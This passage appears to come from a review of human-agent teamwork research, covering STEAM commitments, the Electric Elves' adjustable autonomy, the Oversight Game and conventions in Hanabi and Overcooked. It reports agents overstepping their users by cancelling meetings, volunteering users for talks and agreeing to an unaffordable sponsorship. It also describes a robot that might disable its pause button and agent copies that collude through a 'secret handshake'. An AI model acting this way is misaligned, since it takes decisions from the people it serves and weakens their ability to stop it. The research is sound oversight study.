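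Estimating τ is the difficult part. STEAM assumes that all the agents have the same sensors, so anything one agent sees is also visible to its neighbours. This is reasonable for identical software pilots, but a human pilot may be looking at a map. An agent that assumed she had seen the tanks could fail to tell her about them.

### How well it worked

STEAM's agents took part in about ten large military exercises, and the human pilots who set their missions assessed the agents favourably. In test runs, the company avoided almost all of its earlier breakdowns. Sometimes it still failed, but less badly. For example, when it lost its only scout and had no substitute, it now flew home instead of waiting indefinitely. All 283 of STEAM's rules also worked unchanged in a simulation with up to 16 transport and escort helicopters, and a simulated football team used 110 of them.

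Tambe tested the message rule by comparing three versions of a four-helicopter company in six conditions, including poor visibility and a higher penalty for sending messages. A "balanced" company followed the rule, a "cautious" one sent every message, and a "reckless" one sent messages only when miscoordination would be very harmful. The balanced and cautious companies completed the mission in all six conditions, but the cautious one sent ten to twenty times as many messages. With more than six helicopters, it sent so many that the simulation could no longer run in real time. The reckless company got stuck on the way or at the battle position.

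In the transport simulation, however, the reckless team succeeded with only one or two messages, so the balanced team was sending more than it needed to. When Tambe made the transports arrive late, the reckless team no longer performed properly, but the balanced team still did because of its extra messages.

These results show that one set of teamwork rules can serve several kinds of team, but not that it works better than other general approaches, because the cautious and reckless teams were variants of STEAM. Tambe estimated that matching STEAM's selective communication would take more than a hundred special-purpose rules, but didn't test this. All the team members were software agents, so the tests don't show whether people would keep to the same commitments or find the messages useful.

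### Commitments that others can check

STEAM's commitments depend on what each agent believes, which no program can read directly in a human teammate. Munindar Singh's social commitments avoid this problem because anyone with a record of the messages can check who owes what to whom. In a social commitment, a debtor owes a creditor an action if a condition is met. For example, the scout, as debtor, might owe the company, as creditor, a report if the battle position is clear. The debtor fulfils the commitment by acting, and the creditor can release the debtor from it.

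*A Dynamic Deontic Simplicial Logic for Joint Commitments* (Cignarale and Rincon Galeana, 2026) develops a logic that distinguishes commitments by how the parties communicated. In its example, Alex invites Baldo and Carla to a party. If Carla declines, she has committed herself to staying away and shouldn't count on there being room if she turns up. If she doesn't reply, she has no commitment either way. If each pair privately agrees to come, there are three commitments between pairs but none that binds the whole group. When nobody had assigned any scouts, Tambe's original helicopters waited as though somebody had promised to scout. A record of the commitments made would have shown that there was no such promise.

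A team also needs rules for when to reconsider its commitments. Nicholas Jennings argued in 1993 that all coordination between agents depends on commitments and such rules, for example "drop the goal if it becomes impossible, and tell the others". He called the rules "conventions", which is confusing because they are unrelated to Lewis's conventions, such as which end of a corridor to search first. Cohen and Levesque build one such rule into their definition of a joint persistent goal. Keeping the rules separate lets designers vary them without changing what the agents are committed to. In GRATE*, a system for managing electricity transport that Tambe describes, Jennings distinguished a commitment to the team's goal from a commitment to the recipe, because a team should act differently depending on which one it drops. If a recipe fails, the team may only need a new one.

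### Failures that nobody reports

A member's duty to tell the others begins when it discovers that something has gone wrong, so an agent that doesn't detect its own failure can keep its commitments and still report nothing. Gary Klein, Paul Feltovich, Jeffrey Bradshaw and David Woods warn of agents' "blindness to the limits of their competence" in *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity*, a 2004 text published as a book chapter in 2005.

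They illustrate the problem with a study of cockpit automation by Sarter and Woods. A pilot has programmed altitude limits for an approach when air traffic control changes the runway. When she enters the new runway, the software deletes the limits, although they still apply. The only sign is that two indications disappear from the display. Of 18 experienced pilots in a simulator, four never noticed or understood what had happened, and 12 of the other 14 could not recover before the aircraft broke the limits. A rule requiring the software to report failures would not have helped, because the software was working as its designers intended.

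Klein and colleagues describe a common pattern behind such breakdowns. One partner wrongly assumes that the other knows something. The other doesn't realize he is supposed to know it, so he doesn't ask, and the first partner takes his silence as confirmation. STEAM's message rule can lead to the same mistake if an agent overestimates what a teammate has seen.

Under their Basic Compact, partners must therefore do more than report success or failure. They must keep checking for lost common ground and repair it, acknowledge signals and show how they have understood them, and say if they are dropping out. A partner who notices that something doesn't fit may then correct even an agent that is unaware of its own failure.

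STEAM's role monitoring partly answers this objection, because teammates can infer a failure that the failing agent never reports, provided they can recognise it. A helicopter crash is obvious, but Tambe's football agents often couldn't tell that a teammate had failed to complete a pass, which is one reason the team used so few of the rules.

Klein and colleagues thought that no existing or foreseeable automation could enter fully into the Basic Compact, and that people would have to compensate. Language models can now easily report how they have understood a message, but Klein and colleagues doubted that such reports would catch many misunderstandings, because someone who misunderstands without realising it sees no reason to go into detail. They had more confidence in policies, which are limits on an agent's behaviour that people set and separate software enforces. A faulty agent can't exempt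 itself from a policy, so the person keeps some control even when the agent's own monitoring fails.

### Whether a machine can be committed

Some critics object to the word "commitment". William Clancey argued in 2004 that true collaboration requires a kind of consciousness that lets the partners have projects of their own, so a machine can only be an assistant. Yao holds that current AI systems have no normative commitments and cannot take part in genuine common knowledge. In Yao's view, they produce a "functional illusion" of shared activity, which leads people to trust them more and supervise them less. Yao discusses a case from March 2026 in which a man asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship of 24,000 Swiss francs that he couldn't pay.

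The functional reply is that teammates need certain behaviour, whatever produces it. The waiting helicopters need the scout to persist and report, and they benefit equally whether or not it feels obliged. Klein and colleagues sympathise with Clancey but keep the language of teamwork because it can help designers build automation that surprises people less.

This reply works for coordination but not for responsibility. A person who breaks a promise can explain herself and make amends, but somebody else has to answer for an agent that breaks one. Yao proposes that courts use the interaction log to find where the agent departed from what the user had authorised. Developers would have to build agents that keep this log, check the user's constraints, disclose uncertainty and confirm steps while they work. Yao's approach no longer treats the agent as a party to the promise, but it still lets someone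 trace the action to a person, as human control requires.

### A commitment that gives the person more control

An agent that keeps its options open might seem to leave a person more freedom, because it can still adapt to whatever she turns out to want. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, show that a binding commitment can leave her with more. They measure her power by how many goals she could reach and how reliably:

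power = log₂ Σ P(she reaches the goal, if she has it)^ζ

The sum is over all the goals she might have. A ζ above 1 gives extra weight to reliability, and here ζ is 2. If she can freely choose between two outcomes and bring about either with certainty, she has log₂ 2, or one bit, of power.

In the example, a robot can do task A or task B and doesn't know which one its human partner wants. She has two buttons. The robot can act without waiting for her, let her press a button without telling her what it will do in response, or commit in advance to doing A for one button and B for the other. The last row of the table adds an invented error rate.

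| What the robot does | Chance she gets A if she wants it | Chance she gets B if she wants it | Her power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does A at once | 1 | 0 | 0 bits |
| Plans a response to each button but doesn't tell her | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 bit |
| Commits to a response for each button | 1 | 1 | 1 bit |
| Commits, but she presses the wrong button one time in ten | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.70 bits |

The robot may respond to the buttons in the same way in the second and third rows, but she has more power in the third because she knows what the buttons do. If she pressed the right button less than about 71% of the time, the commitment would give her less power by this measure than a robot that simply did A.

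Heitzig and Potham model a person who expects the worst action that the robot hasn't ruled out. They chose this assumption to give the robot a reason to make commitments, and don't claim that it is realistic. The result in this example doesn't depend on it, because a person who treated the robot's possible actions as equally likely still couldn't tell the unlabelled buttons apart and would have to guess.

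They also prove a more general result for one person and one robot, both perfectly rational. The robot can commit at the start to a plan that specifies its response to every situation, and committing doesn't change the person's goals or habits. If the robot commits to the best such plan, the person has at least as much power as she would have without the commitment. This is because the robot would follow the same plan either way, and a person who knows the plan can choose at least as well as one who doesn't.

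The proof doesn't cover several people with conflicting goals, and Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that a robot generally couldn't explain every detail of a complicated plan. Their small simulation, in which a robot learned to fetch a key and open a door for a person, didn't test commitments.

The case for commitments is also separate from the paper's larger proposal to build AI systems whose objective is human power. By the paper's own analysis, a robot with that objective might disable its pause button if it calculated that its help gave the human enough power. A designer who wants the human to be able to stop the robot should therefore make its response to the button a fixed commitment rather than leave it to the robot's calculation.

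Real commitments also cover far fewer situations than the complete plan in the proof. If she presses the button for A and then learns that A is dangerous, a robot that must finish the task leaves her worse off than one she can release from it.

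## When an assistant should ask, wait or act: the Electric Elves

When Tambe's group used STEAM in its own offices, some of the teammates were people, who might be driving or in another meeting when an agent needed an answer. The Electric Elves were a team of software assistants at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute. The system ran around the clock from 1 June 2000, according to *Electric Elves* (Chalupsky, Gil and colleagues, 2002). Each user had a personal agent called Friday, after Robinson Crusoe's servant. Friday tracked its user's location, rescheduled meetings, ordered lunch and put its user forward to speak at research meetings. It contacted the user through a workstation, mobile phone or handheld computer.

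Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2002), in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, describe how the agents decided when to consult people. Ten people used the system heavily between June and December 2000, and the agents monitored nearly 700 meetings. Most of the users knew the system well, since Tambe's group tested it on themselves, according to USC Viterbi's news story *The Hardest Working Elves in Cyberspace* (2001).

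The agents' most frequent and most difficult task was judging whether a user would get to a meeting on time. Friday might detect that she was across town, but only she knew whether she still meant to come. Her colleagues sat waiting in the meeting room if Friday didn't notify them, but wrongly delaying or cancelling the meeting disrupted everyone's day.

### What the learned rules got wrong

In the first version, Friday learned its rules from its user. Each time a decision came up, it recorded roughly a dozen facts about the situation, then asked her what to do and whether it should make such decisions alone in future. It used her answers to build two decision trees, which are sets of branching questions that end in a recommendation. One recommended an action, and the other determined whether Friday should take that action itself or leave the decision to her.

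Early tests went well, but if the second tree left a decision to the user, Friday waited for her answer indefinitely while her colleagues waited too. The researchers added a time limit, so that Friday acted alone if she hadn't replied within five minutes. This helped, but once the system was running all day, it made some memorable mistakes:

- Tambe's agent cancelled his meeting with the division director, because it had generalised too far from a few examples.
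- Pynadath's agent cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the five minutes ran out.
- One agent delayed a meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time. It was following a learned rule correctly, but the rule took no account of the nuisance to everyone else.
- Tambe's agent volunteered him for a presentation that he didn't want to give, again after the time limit had passed.

More training examples might have corrected some of these rules. The time limit had a more basic flaw. When an agent leaves a decision to its user, the user is better placed to make it, and five minutes later the agent usually has no more information than before. The limit was also the same for a chat between two colleagues and a meeting with the director.

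Other researchers had proposed better reasons for asking. An agent could consult the person when it was uncertain, when a mistake might do serious harm, or when the expected benefit of asking was higher than that of acting. But an agent using these methods still chose only once between acting and asking, often on the assumption that the person would answer promptly. That is reasonable for one person at a workstation, where a late answer holds up nobody else. In a team, other people's work may depend on the answer, so the agent also needs a plan for what to do if none comes.

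### Planning for a late reply

Scerri and colleagues call such a plan a transfer-of-control strategy. It lists, in order, who holds the decision and for how long, and it can include actions that allow more time. They write H for the human, A for the agent and D for a change to the team's arrangements, such as delaying the meeting. Under the strategy H(5)A, Friday asks the user, waits up to five minutes and then decides. Under HDHA, it asks her, delays the meeting if she doesn't answer, gives her more time and then decides. The strategy ends as soon as whoever holds the decision makes it.

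To compare strategies, they calculate the expected utility of each one. In slightly simplified notation:

expected utility = ∫ P(t) × [Q(t) − W(t)] dt

Q(t) is the expected quality of a decision by whoever holds it at time t, and reflects both the chance of a mistake and the harm it would do. P(t) is the probability density of a decision at time t, so its integral from the start to a given moment is the probability of a decision by then. W(t) is how much having waited until t harms the team.

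Delaying the meeting sets back the clock on which waiting costs build up. If the agent delays it by d minutes at time s, and the delay itself has a cost c, the total cost of a decision at a later time t is:

W(s) + [W(t − d) − W(s − d)] + c

The first term is the penalty for waiting before the delay, and the bracket is the penalty for waiting since then, measured on the new clock.

Here is an example with invented numbers. A meeting is due to start now, at 3:00, and the user isn't there. Her decision would be worth 10 and Friday's only 4, because Friday may guess wrongly. At the end of each five-minute period, there is a 40% chance that she will reply if she hasn't already. The total loss from waiting is 1 by 3:05, 3 by 3:10 and 7 by 3:15, and it roughly doubles every five minutes until it reaches 63 at 3:30, when everyone gives up. Friday can also postpone the meeting to 3:15, at a loss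 of 2.

| Strategy | Calculation | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Act now | 4 − 0 | 4.0 |
| Ask and wait for as long as it takes | 10 − 9.9 | 0.1 |
| Ask, then act at 3:10 | 0.4 × 9 + 0.24 × 7 + 0.36 × 1 | 5.6 |
| Ask, postpone at 3:05, then act at 3:15 | 0.4 × 9 + 0.384 × 7 + 0.216 × 1 | 6.5 |

In the last row, there is a 40% chance that she replies by 3:05, at a cost of 1. If she doesn't, Friday postpones the meeting, which raises the total cost to 3 and prevents further waiting costs until 3:15. There is a 38.4% chance that she replies in those ten minutes, and a 21.6% chance that Friday has to decide for itself.

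Waiting indefinitely is the worst strategy, even though she has a 95% chance of replying by 3:30. About half of its expected cost comes from the 8% of cases in which the cost of waiting reaches its maximum. Postponing would no longer be best if the meeting were a lecture to a full hall and moving it cost 6. The last strategy would then be worth only 4.1, and Friday should ask and then act at 3:10.

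Scerri and colleagues prove some general results about when each step is worth including. No single strategy is best in all circumstances. The agent should eventually take the decision back if the expected harm from waiting longer outweighs the benefit of having the person decide. If that harm grows at a steady rate and she is equally likely to reply at any moment, an agent that was right to ask should keep waiting, because its prospects never get worse. A delay is most useful when she is moderately likely to reply, since the extra time is wasted if she probably won't reply and unnecessary if she probably will in a moment.

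### The planned strategies in use

Friday used a Markov decision process to choose strategies during the day. This kind of model lists the situations that can arise, the actions available in each, and the probability and value of each outcome. An algorithm then works out the best action for every situation. The model of a single meeting had about 2,800 situations, based on factors such as where the user was, how long it was until the meeting and how often Friday had already moved it. The designers gave each further delay a larger penalty and ruled out a fourth delay.

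Their estimates for the values in the formula show why one fixed rule had failed. Users took about five minutes on average to answer a message on their workstation, an hour to answer one on a handheld computer, and two days to decide whether to give a talk. When the user was in her office and had an active part in a small meeting, the calculated utility was 14.8 for acting at once, −277 for waiting indefinitely, and about 42 for asking and then acting. When she was away from the department and was a passive participant in a large meeting, asking first was worth no more than acting at once. Friday's strategies largely matched these calculations, except that it often delayed a meeting before asking anyone.

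Most users had about half their meetings delayed or cancelled, and the agents usually made at least half of these changes without being told to. The agents also ran auctions to choose speakers for research meetings, with each user's Friday agent bidding on their behalf. The software chose the speaker in five of seven auctions, and a person stepped in for the other two because of unusual circumstances, such as a first-time visitor.

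Scerri and colleagues report that the agents never repeated the serious mistakes of the first version. Their remaining errors were mostly small, such as asking a user a few minutes too early. This is encouraging, but the developers were comparing two versions of their own system, without a controlled test. Some users also came to meetings a minute or two early in case their agent decided they were late and moved the meeting, so part of the improvement may have come from people adapting to the software. When a later version for travellers went to DARPA, the US defence research agency, "things did not go exactly as planned", according to *Beyond the elves* (Knoblock, Ambite and colleagues, 2008).

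The auctions also showed that the planning could be more elaborate than necessary. Conditions hardly varied between auctions, so the researchers replaced the decision process with three lines of code that gave the human leader a chance to choose and then let the agent decide. When they replayed the logs of three auctions, the short program closed them at nearly the same times.

When the researchers varied the assumed penalty to the team for rescheduling a meeting, Friday asked its user most often at intermediate values. It had less need to ask at the extremes, because it could safely move the meeting if the penalty was low and safely rule that out if the penalty was very high. The agent therefore didn't always consult its user more when a change would be worse for the team, although she might well want a say in those cases.

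Users could set constraints, which took precedence over the calculation. Some barred their agents from moving meetings to lunchtime. Others required their agents to ask them in particular situations, for example when a meeting was starting and they were in their offices, where they knew they would always answer. Ten such constraints, combined from all the users, ruled out 1,180 of the 2,760 situations in that version of the model. The software also needed 28% less time to compute its strategies, so in this case giving people more control made planning easier.

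### A game of acting and asking

Friday's model represents the user as a source of answers that arrive after a random time. But a person also decides how closely to watch an agent, and that decision may depend on how often the agent asks. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) models both the agent's choice to ask and the person's choice to watch. It adds a simple layer of control to an agent that has already been trained. At each step the agent proposes an action and chooses either to "play" (carry it out) or to "ask", and at the same time the person chooses to "trust" or to "oversee".

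| | Person trusts | Person oversees |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent plays** | The proposed action goes ahead | The proposed action goes ahead |
| **Agent asks** | The proposed action goes ahead | The person can approve it, replace it or shut the agent down |

The person can't stop an agent that plays. Overman and Bayati chose this rule to represent settings where forced intervention is impractical or impossible, and to study what would lead an agent to ask of its own accord. They prove that, under two conditions, if an agent gains by switching from asking to playing in some situation, the switch cannot make the person worse off.

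Under the first condition, the interaction must be a Markov potential game. This means that there is a single shared score, the potential Φ, and whenever either party changes its own behaviour, its own expected value changes by exactly as much as Φ. Each party's value V is then the potential plus a remainder U that depends only on what the other party does:

V(agent) = Φ + U(agent), where U(agent) depends only on the person's behaviour

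V(person) = Φ + U(person), where U(person) depends only on the agent's behaviour

The second condition is that U(person) doesn't fall when the agent switches from asking to playing. Overman and Bayati call this the ask-burden assumption, because it fits cases where being asked is a burden.

To prove this, suppose the agent switches to playing and gains by it. The person's behaviour hasn't changed, so neither has U(agent), and the whole gain must come from a rise in Φ. The person's value includes the same rise in Φ, and by the second condition U(person) hasn't fallen, so her value can't have fallen either.

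Without the first condition, the agent may gain at her expense. For example, an assistant rewarded for every task it completes would gain by booking a flight without asking, even if she paid for the wrong one. The second condition fails if being asked is good for her, perhaps because it keeps her informed and her skills fresh, as it might for the drone operators. If playing raises Φ by 2 but lowers U(person) by 5 because she loses track of the work, the agent gains 2 and she loses 3 overall.

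Designers can satisfy both conditions by giving the agent and the person the same reward, but then they learn little from the theorem, since whatever benefits one benefits the other by definition. They also have to make sure that the reward reflects what the person cares about. In the version that Overman and Bayati test, both parties lose points for unsafe actions, for asking and for overseeing. Somebody has to specify in advance which actions are unsafe.

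If the rewards match only approximately, a weaker guarantee holds. Suppose each party's reward at every step is a shared amount plus a private amount of at most κ in either direction. When the agent gains by playing, the person's loss is at most:

4κ / (1 − γ)

The discount factor γ is the weight given to each step relative to the one before. With γ at 0.99, as in one of their experiments, a private amount of only 0.1 per step allows a loss of up to 40. The penalty for an unsafe action in that experiment was 50, so the guarantee could be too weak to be useful even when the two rewards are almost the same.

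That experiment used a small grid world. The agent had already learned a route to a goal when the researchers put lava across the route in three places. The overseer knew only how to avoid the lava, and it replaced dangerous moves with random safe ones. The two simulated players learned to ask and oversee near the lava, and after training the agent reached the goal without entering the lava.

In a more realistic test, Overman and Bayati adapted 144 tasks in which an assistant uses software tools. In one, the assistant has to give guests access to a smart lock, but the instructions don't make clear which guests or for how long. A language model with about 30 billion parameters made the agent's choices, and a separately trained copy played the human. On 30 tasks not used for training, the agent asked at 99.4% of the risky steps and 3.9% of the safe ones. The simulated human oversaw 99.8% of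 the risky steps and 2.7% of the safe ones.

Two models can therefore learn to match their choices without exchanging messages, but no people took part. The researchers also built the tasks so that a step was always safe when the agent asked and the human oversaw. A real overseer might miss the problem or reply too late, a difficulty the Elves' strategies addressed.

### Authority in current assistants

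The designers of the Electric Elves had to plan for four kinds of decision. An assistant built on a language model may have access to someone's calendar, email and many other services, and can meet situations that no designer has considered. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2026) uses such an assistant as its example. The paper is part of a report from the research community around AAMAS, a conference on autonomous agents and multi-agent systems. In the example, the assistant has to organise a busy week, and it may be acceptable for the assistant to move a routine appointment but not to cancel an important meeting like the one Tambe's agent cancelled.

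Mirsky and colleagues find that authority is poorly managed in current agents because people specify the result they want much more clearly than who may decide what along the way. A user may be happy for an agent to gather information but expect to make any important decision herself. The agent then has to choose when to act, ask, wait, interrupt, refuse or hand over control, and some of its actions may already be under way when she replies. Asking her to approve every step becomes a burden, and her approval means little if she lacks the time, context or expertise to judge.

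They see a similar gap in commitments. Developers have built shared protocols that connect agents to tools and to one another, but connecting them doesn't establish who is responsible for a subtask, which commitments the parties share, or how the plan should change if someone can't do their part. Joint intentions and SharedPlans were designed to answer these kinds of questions.

Mirsky and colleagues would reuse several older methods. Transfer-of-control strategies, with later extensions for urgent and interruptible actions, could determine when an agent acts, asks for information, seeks permission or returns control. Other models compare the value of an answer with the disruption caused by asking. User constraints like those in the Electric Elves could limit an agent's tools, resources and range of tasks. The software that coordinates several agents should also record responsibilities and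 outstanding commitments, so that when one agent fails, the others adjust their plans instead of the system simply calling the model again.

The authors come from the field whose methods they recommend. One of them, Munindar Singh, developed social commitments. They also blame recent security incidents, including the one that the AI company Hugging Face disclosed in July 2026, partly on language-model researchers' failure to look back at this literature. They don't show that the older methods would have prevented any of them.

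The methods would also need work before they suited current agents. Friday's designers could estimate how long a user took to answer and how much harm a late start would do. An agent with dozens of tools would need such estimates for far more kinds of decision, and would also have to allow for actions it can't undo. Mirsky and colleagues suggest that language models could supply some of the knowledge that engineers used to enter by hand, if someone checks it. They add that an agent should stay within the limits its user has chosen, even as it becomes more autonomous.

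## Conventions formed in play: Hanabi and Overcooked

Some users of the Electric Elves got into the habit of coming to meetings early because of their agents. Partners who work together repeatedly often settle into habits like this without discussing them. David Lewis explained what holds such habits in place in *Convention* (1969). (Jennings's "conventions", the rules for dropping a commitment, are something else.)

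One of Lewis's examples comes from Oberlin, Ohio, where the telephone exchange used to cut off local calls after three minutes. If both people rang back, they found the line busy, and if both waited, nothing happened. In this table, 1 means they are talking again and 0 means they aren't.

| | The other person rings back | The other person waits |
|---|---|---|
| **The original caller rings back** | 0 | 1 |
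| **The original caller waits** | 1 | 0 |

The game has two stable solutions. In each, one person rings and the other waits, and neither gains by changing alone. People in Oberlin settled on the original caller ringing back. On Lewis's account, this was a convention because nearly everyone did it, expected others to do it, and preferred to do it as long as others did, although another arrangement would also have worked. All of this had to be common knowledge, but nobody had to agree to it. People can come to expect a solution because it happened last time or because it stands out.

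The solutions don't have to be equally good. Suppose a call is worth only 0.8 if the other person rings back, because she has to look up the number. If people already have that habit, it remains stable, because anyone who drops it alone gets 0.

### Training with a copy

Developers often train a game-playing agent by self-play, in which it improves by playing with or against a copy of itself. This has produced superhuman agents for chess and Go. In a cooperative game, the two copies can settle on any stable solution, but they always both settle on the same one because they learn together. A separately trained agent may settle on a different one.

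*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a game of ten levers. Two strangers each choose a lever without communicating, and they score only if they choose the same one. Nine of the levers look alike and are worth 1 point each, and the tenth is worth 0.9. An agent trained by self-play settles on one of the nine because they are worth more, and it always scores 1 when paired with a copy of itself. It matches a separately trained agent that has also settled on one of the nine only one time in nine, for an average score of 0.11. If both agents choose the tenth lever, they score 0.9 every time.

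Hu and colleagues' method, other-play, finds the tenth lever by changing what the agent trains for. Let J(π, π′) be the expected score when one player follows strategy π and the other follows π′, and let φ be a relabelling of the parts of the game that are interchangeable. Self-play looks for the π with the highest J(π, π), whereas other-play looks for the π with the highest value of:

average over all φ of J(π, φ(π))

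If π is "choose the third lever", the relabelled partner is equally likely to choose any of the nine, so the average reward is 0.11. The tenth lever has a different reward, so relabelling can't swap it with another lever, and choosing it gives an average of 0.9. It would still be the better choice if its reward were only 0.2.

This reasoning assumes that the partner reasons in the same way and the nine levers are indistinguishable. If the levers were in a row, two people might both choose the one on the far left and get 1, while an agent that chose the tenth would get nothing when paired with either of them.

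### Hints in Hanabi

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players hold their cards facing outwards, so each sees everyone's cards except her own. The team builds a stack in each of five colours, in order from 1 to 5, for a maximum of 25 points. On her turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or uses one of the team's limited hints to point out all the cards of one colour or number in a partner's hand. The team loses a life for each card played out of order, and the game ends after three such mistakes.

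Hints are scarce, so good players read more into them than their literal meaning. For example, partners might take a hint about a single card to mean "play this now". Agents trained by self-play develop their own codes. One of Hu and colleagues' agents used a hint about a particular colour to mean "discard your first card", while an agent from another training run took the same hint to mean "play your second card". In *The Hanabi Challenge*, Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019) had already found that learning agents from separate runs scored barely above zero when they played together.

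The colours in Hanabi are interchangeable, so Hu and colleagues shuffled them differently for each player during training. They also tried giving the agents the extra task of predicting whether each of their own cards was playable. They trained twelve agents by each method and paired them up.

| Training | Average score with own training partner | Average score with separately trained agents |
|---|---|---|
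| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play with shuffled colours | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play with the prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Self-play with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Someone who saw only the first column could not have predicted the failure in the second. Shuffling didn't remove every code, since an agent could still use a colour hint, whatever the colour, to mean "play your fifth card".

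Twenty members of a board game club, none of them experts, then played one game with the best agent trained by both methods and one with an earlier self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the first agent and lost all three lives in 45% of games, compared with 9.15 points and 85% of games with the self-play agent. *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021) reports that pairs of people on a Hanabi website average 17, though studies may count lost games differently. The self-play agent had averaged 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their random starting point, so even a good score with other agents doesn't guarantee a good one with people.

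### A partner people disliked

People can also dislike a partner that scores well. In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021) had people play Hanabi with a learned agent and with a bot that used hand-written rules, without telling them which was which. The learned agent's training was meant to prepare it for unfamiliar partners. The scores did not differ significantly, but the players clearly preferred the rule-based bot. According to MIT's *Artificial intelligence is smart, but does it play well with others?*, they found the learned agent unpredictable, unreliable and untrustworthy, and felt negatively about it even when the team scored well.

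In a later experiment with 241 people, reported in *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025), the team's final score predicted people's preferences for AI teammates less well than did measures of the agent's own play, such as the variety of its actions and its ability to play with other agents. This supports the distinction between scoring well and being a welcome partner.

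An unpredictable partner is also hard to supervise. A person may see every hint the agent gives and still be unable to correct the agent, because she doesn't know what the hints mean.

People have the same difficulty with one another. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) compared agents trained to play like humans with human experts who had each played for over 500 hours. The agents scored higher than the experts when paired with anonymous strangers of mixed skill. When the strangers were also experts, the human experts scored clearly higher, though the groups were small. Presumably the experts shared conventions that beginners don't know, and these helped only with partners who knew them too.

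### Learning to share a kitchen

Researchers have also tested partners in versions of Overcooked. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) describes one in which two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup, pour it into a dish and deliver it, as often as they can before time runs out. Both can see the whole kitchen, but they get in each other's way. In one layout they move around a ring-shaped corridor, and they collide unless both go clockwise or both go anticlockwise.

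Carroll and colleagues point out that assuming the other player will play perfectly is safe in a competitive game but not in a cooperative one. A chess program designed for its opponent's best reply does better than predicted if the opponent blunders. But if a cook in Overcooked leaves the onions to her partner because that would be the most efficient division of work, and the partner goes for a plate instead, no soup gets made.

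Researchers recorded pairs of people playing Overcooked, trained a neural network to imitate them, and then trained an agent with this human model as its partner. Sixty people each played five layouts with one of three agents, which were trained with the human model, by self-play, or in a group of agents learning together. The agent trained with the human model scored significantly higher overall. It did better than both others in three layouts and about as well as the better of them in the other two, where the human model was poor.

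The difference was smaller than in simulation, probably because people adapted to the other agents. In the ring, those agents usually kept to one direction and collided with the person repeatedly until she gave way. In a cramped kitchen, they always carried the soup out by the same route, even with someone standing in it, so people learned to keep clear. Conventions formed in these games only because people adapted to the agents, which did not adapt in return.

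Two years later, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, trained an agent with many different artificial partners instead of a human model. They trained 32 agents by self-play from different random starting points, so that the agents could settle on different conventions. They kept three versions of each: untrained, halfway to its final score, and fully trained. The new agent then learned to play with all 96 versions, which were no longer learning, so it had to adapt to them.

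Strouse and colleagues recruited 114 people to play 20 one-minute games each with differently trained agents. Teams with the new agent delivered significantly more soup on average than teams with any other agent, including one trained on a human model, and people preferred the new agent to all the others. In tests with an imitation of human play, agents that had trained with less skilled partners as well as finished ones delivered 10.6 soups per game, compared with 4.7 for agents that had trained only with finished ones. The comparison with the human-model method was perhaps a little unfair, because Strouse and colleagues based their model on recordings of five games per layout, while Carroll and colleagues had at least twelve.

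Partners can differ in convention and skill yet all pursue the same goal. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of a person who dislikes onions and collects only tomatoes. An agent trained by Strouse and colleagues' method ignored what she was doing and added onions, which made the soup worthless. All its training partners had pursued the highest score, so it had no experience with a partner who had other preferences. To help her, an agent would need to train with partners who sometimes choose a lower-scoring dish.

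### Separating the task from the partner

*On the Critical Role of Conventions in Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (Shih, Sawhney and colleagues, 2021) presents a learning agent that represents the rules of a task separately from the conventions it has formed with a particular partner. When the agent changes partners, it keeps the part that represents the rules. Similarly, a cook who gets a new colleague still knows the kitchen, and two cooks who move to a new kitchen together still know how to work with each other.

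In the kitchen, the task part would include knowing that soup needs three onions and that somebody has to fetch a dish. The partner part would include knowing that this person walks clockwise and leaves the dishes to the agent. With a new partner, the agent has to learn only the partner part. If the old partner moves with the agent to a kitchen with a different layout, the agent can start by assuming that she will still walk clockwise. This works only if people carry their habits from one task to another, so Shih and colleagues also studied pairs of people to see whether they do.

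The separation could also give a person more control. If she wanted to get rid of a habit that had formed between her and the agent, she could in principle reset the partner part without making the agent forget how to cook. She could not do this with an agent that stores everything together. However, the partner part consists of learned numbers, so she would still need the agent to tell her in plain language which habit it had learned.

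An agent needs examples of different conventions to learn about them, but separate training runs may keep producing the same few. In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh (2023) therefore trained each new agent to do well with a copy of itself and badly with the agents they had already trained. Two Overcooked agents that walk around the ring in the same direction do well together, so the second adds no new convention.

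Two copies can exploit this objective by learning a secret handshake, such as an extra step to the left at the start, and deliberately playing badly with anyone who doesn't give it. They then score badly with the other agents even though they cook in the same way. Sarkar and colleagues discouraged this by also training the copies together from situations that one of them had reached with an earlier agent. Since a copy could now have a cooperative partner in any of these situations, sabotage was no longer a good strategy. They used the resulting conventions to train an agent to play with people. In Overcooked games with people, this agent did better than agents trained by earlier methods and, according to Sarkar and colleagues, reached the level of an expert human player.

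### An agent that tries to lead

All these agents learn to follow whatever convention their partner brings. If the partner is also a follower, each may wait for the other to start, or both may keep to a poor convention that either was willing to drop. *ConventionPlay* (Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin, 2026) compares this to a chef joining a kitchen. She can fit in with how the others work or, if she sees a better way, try to reassign the jobs in the hope that they can adapt.

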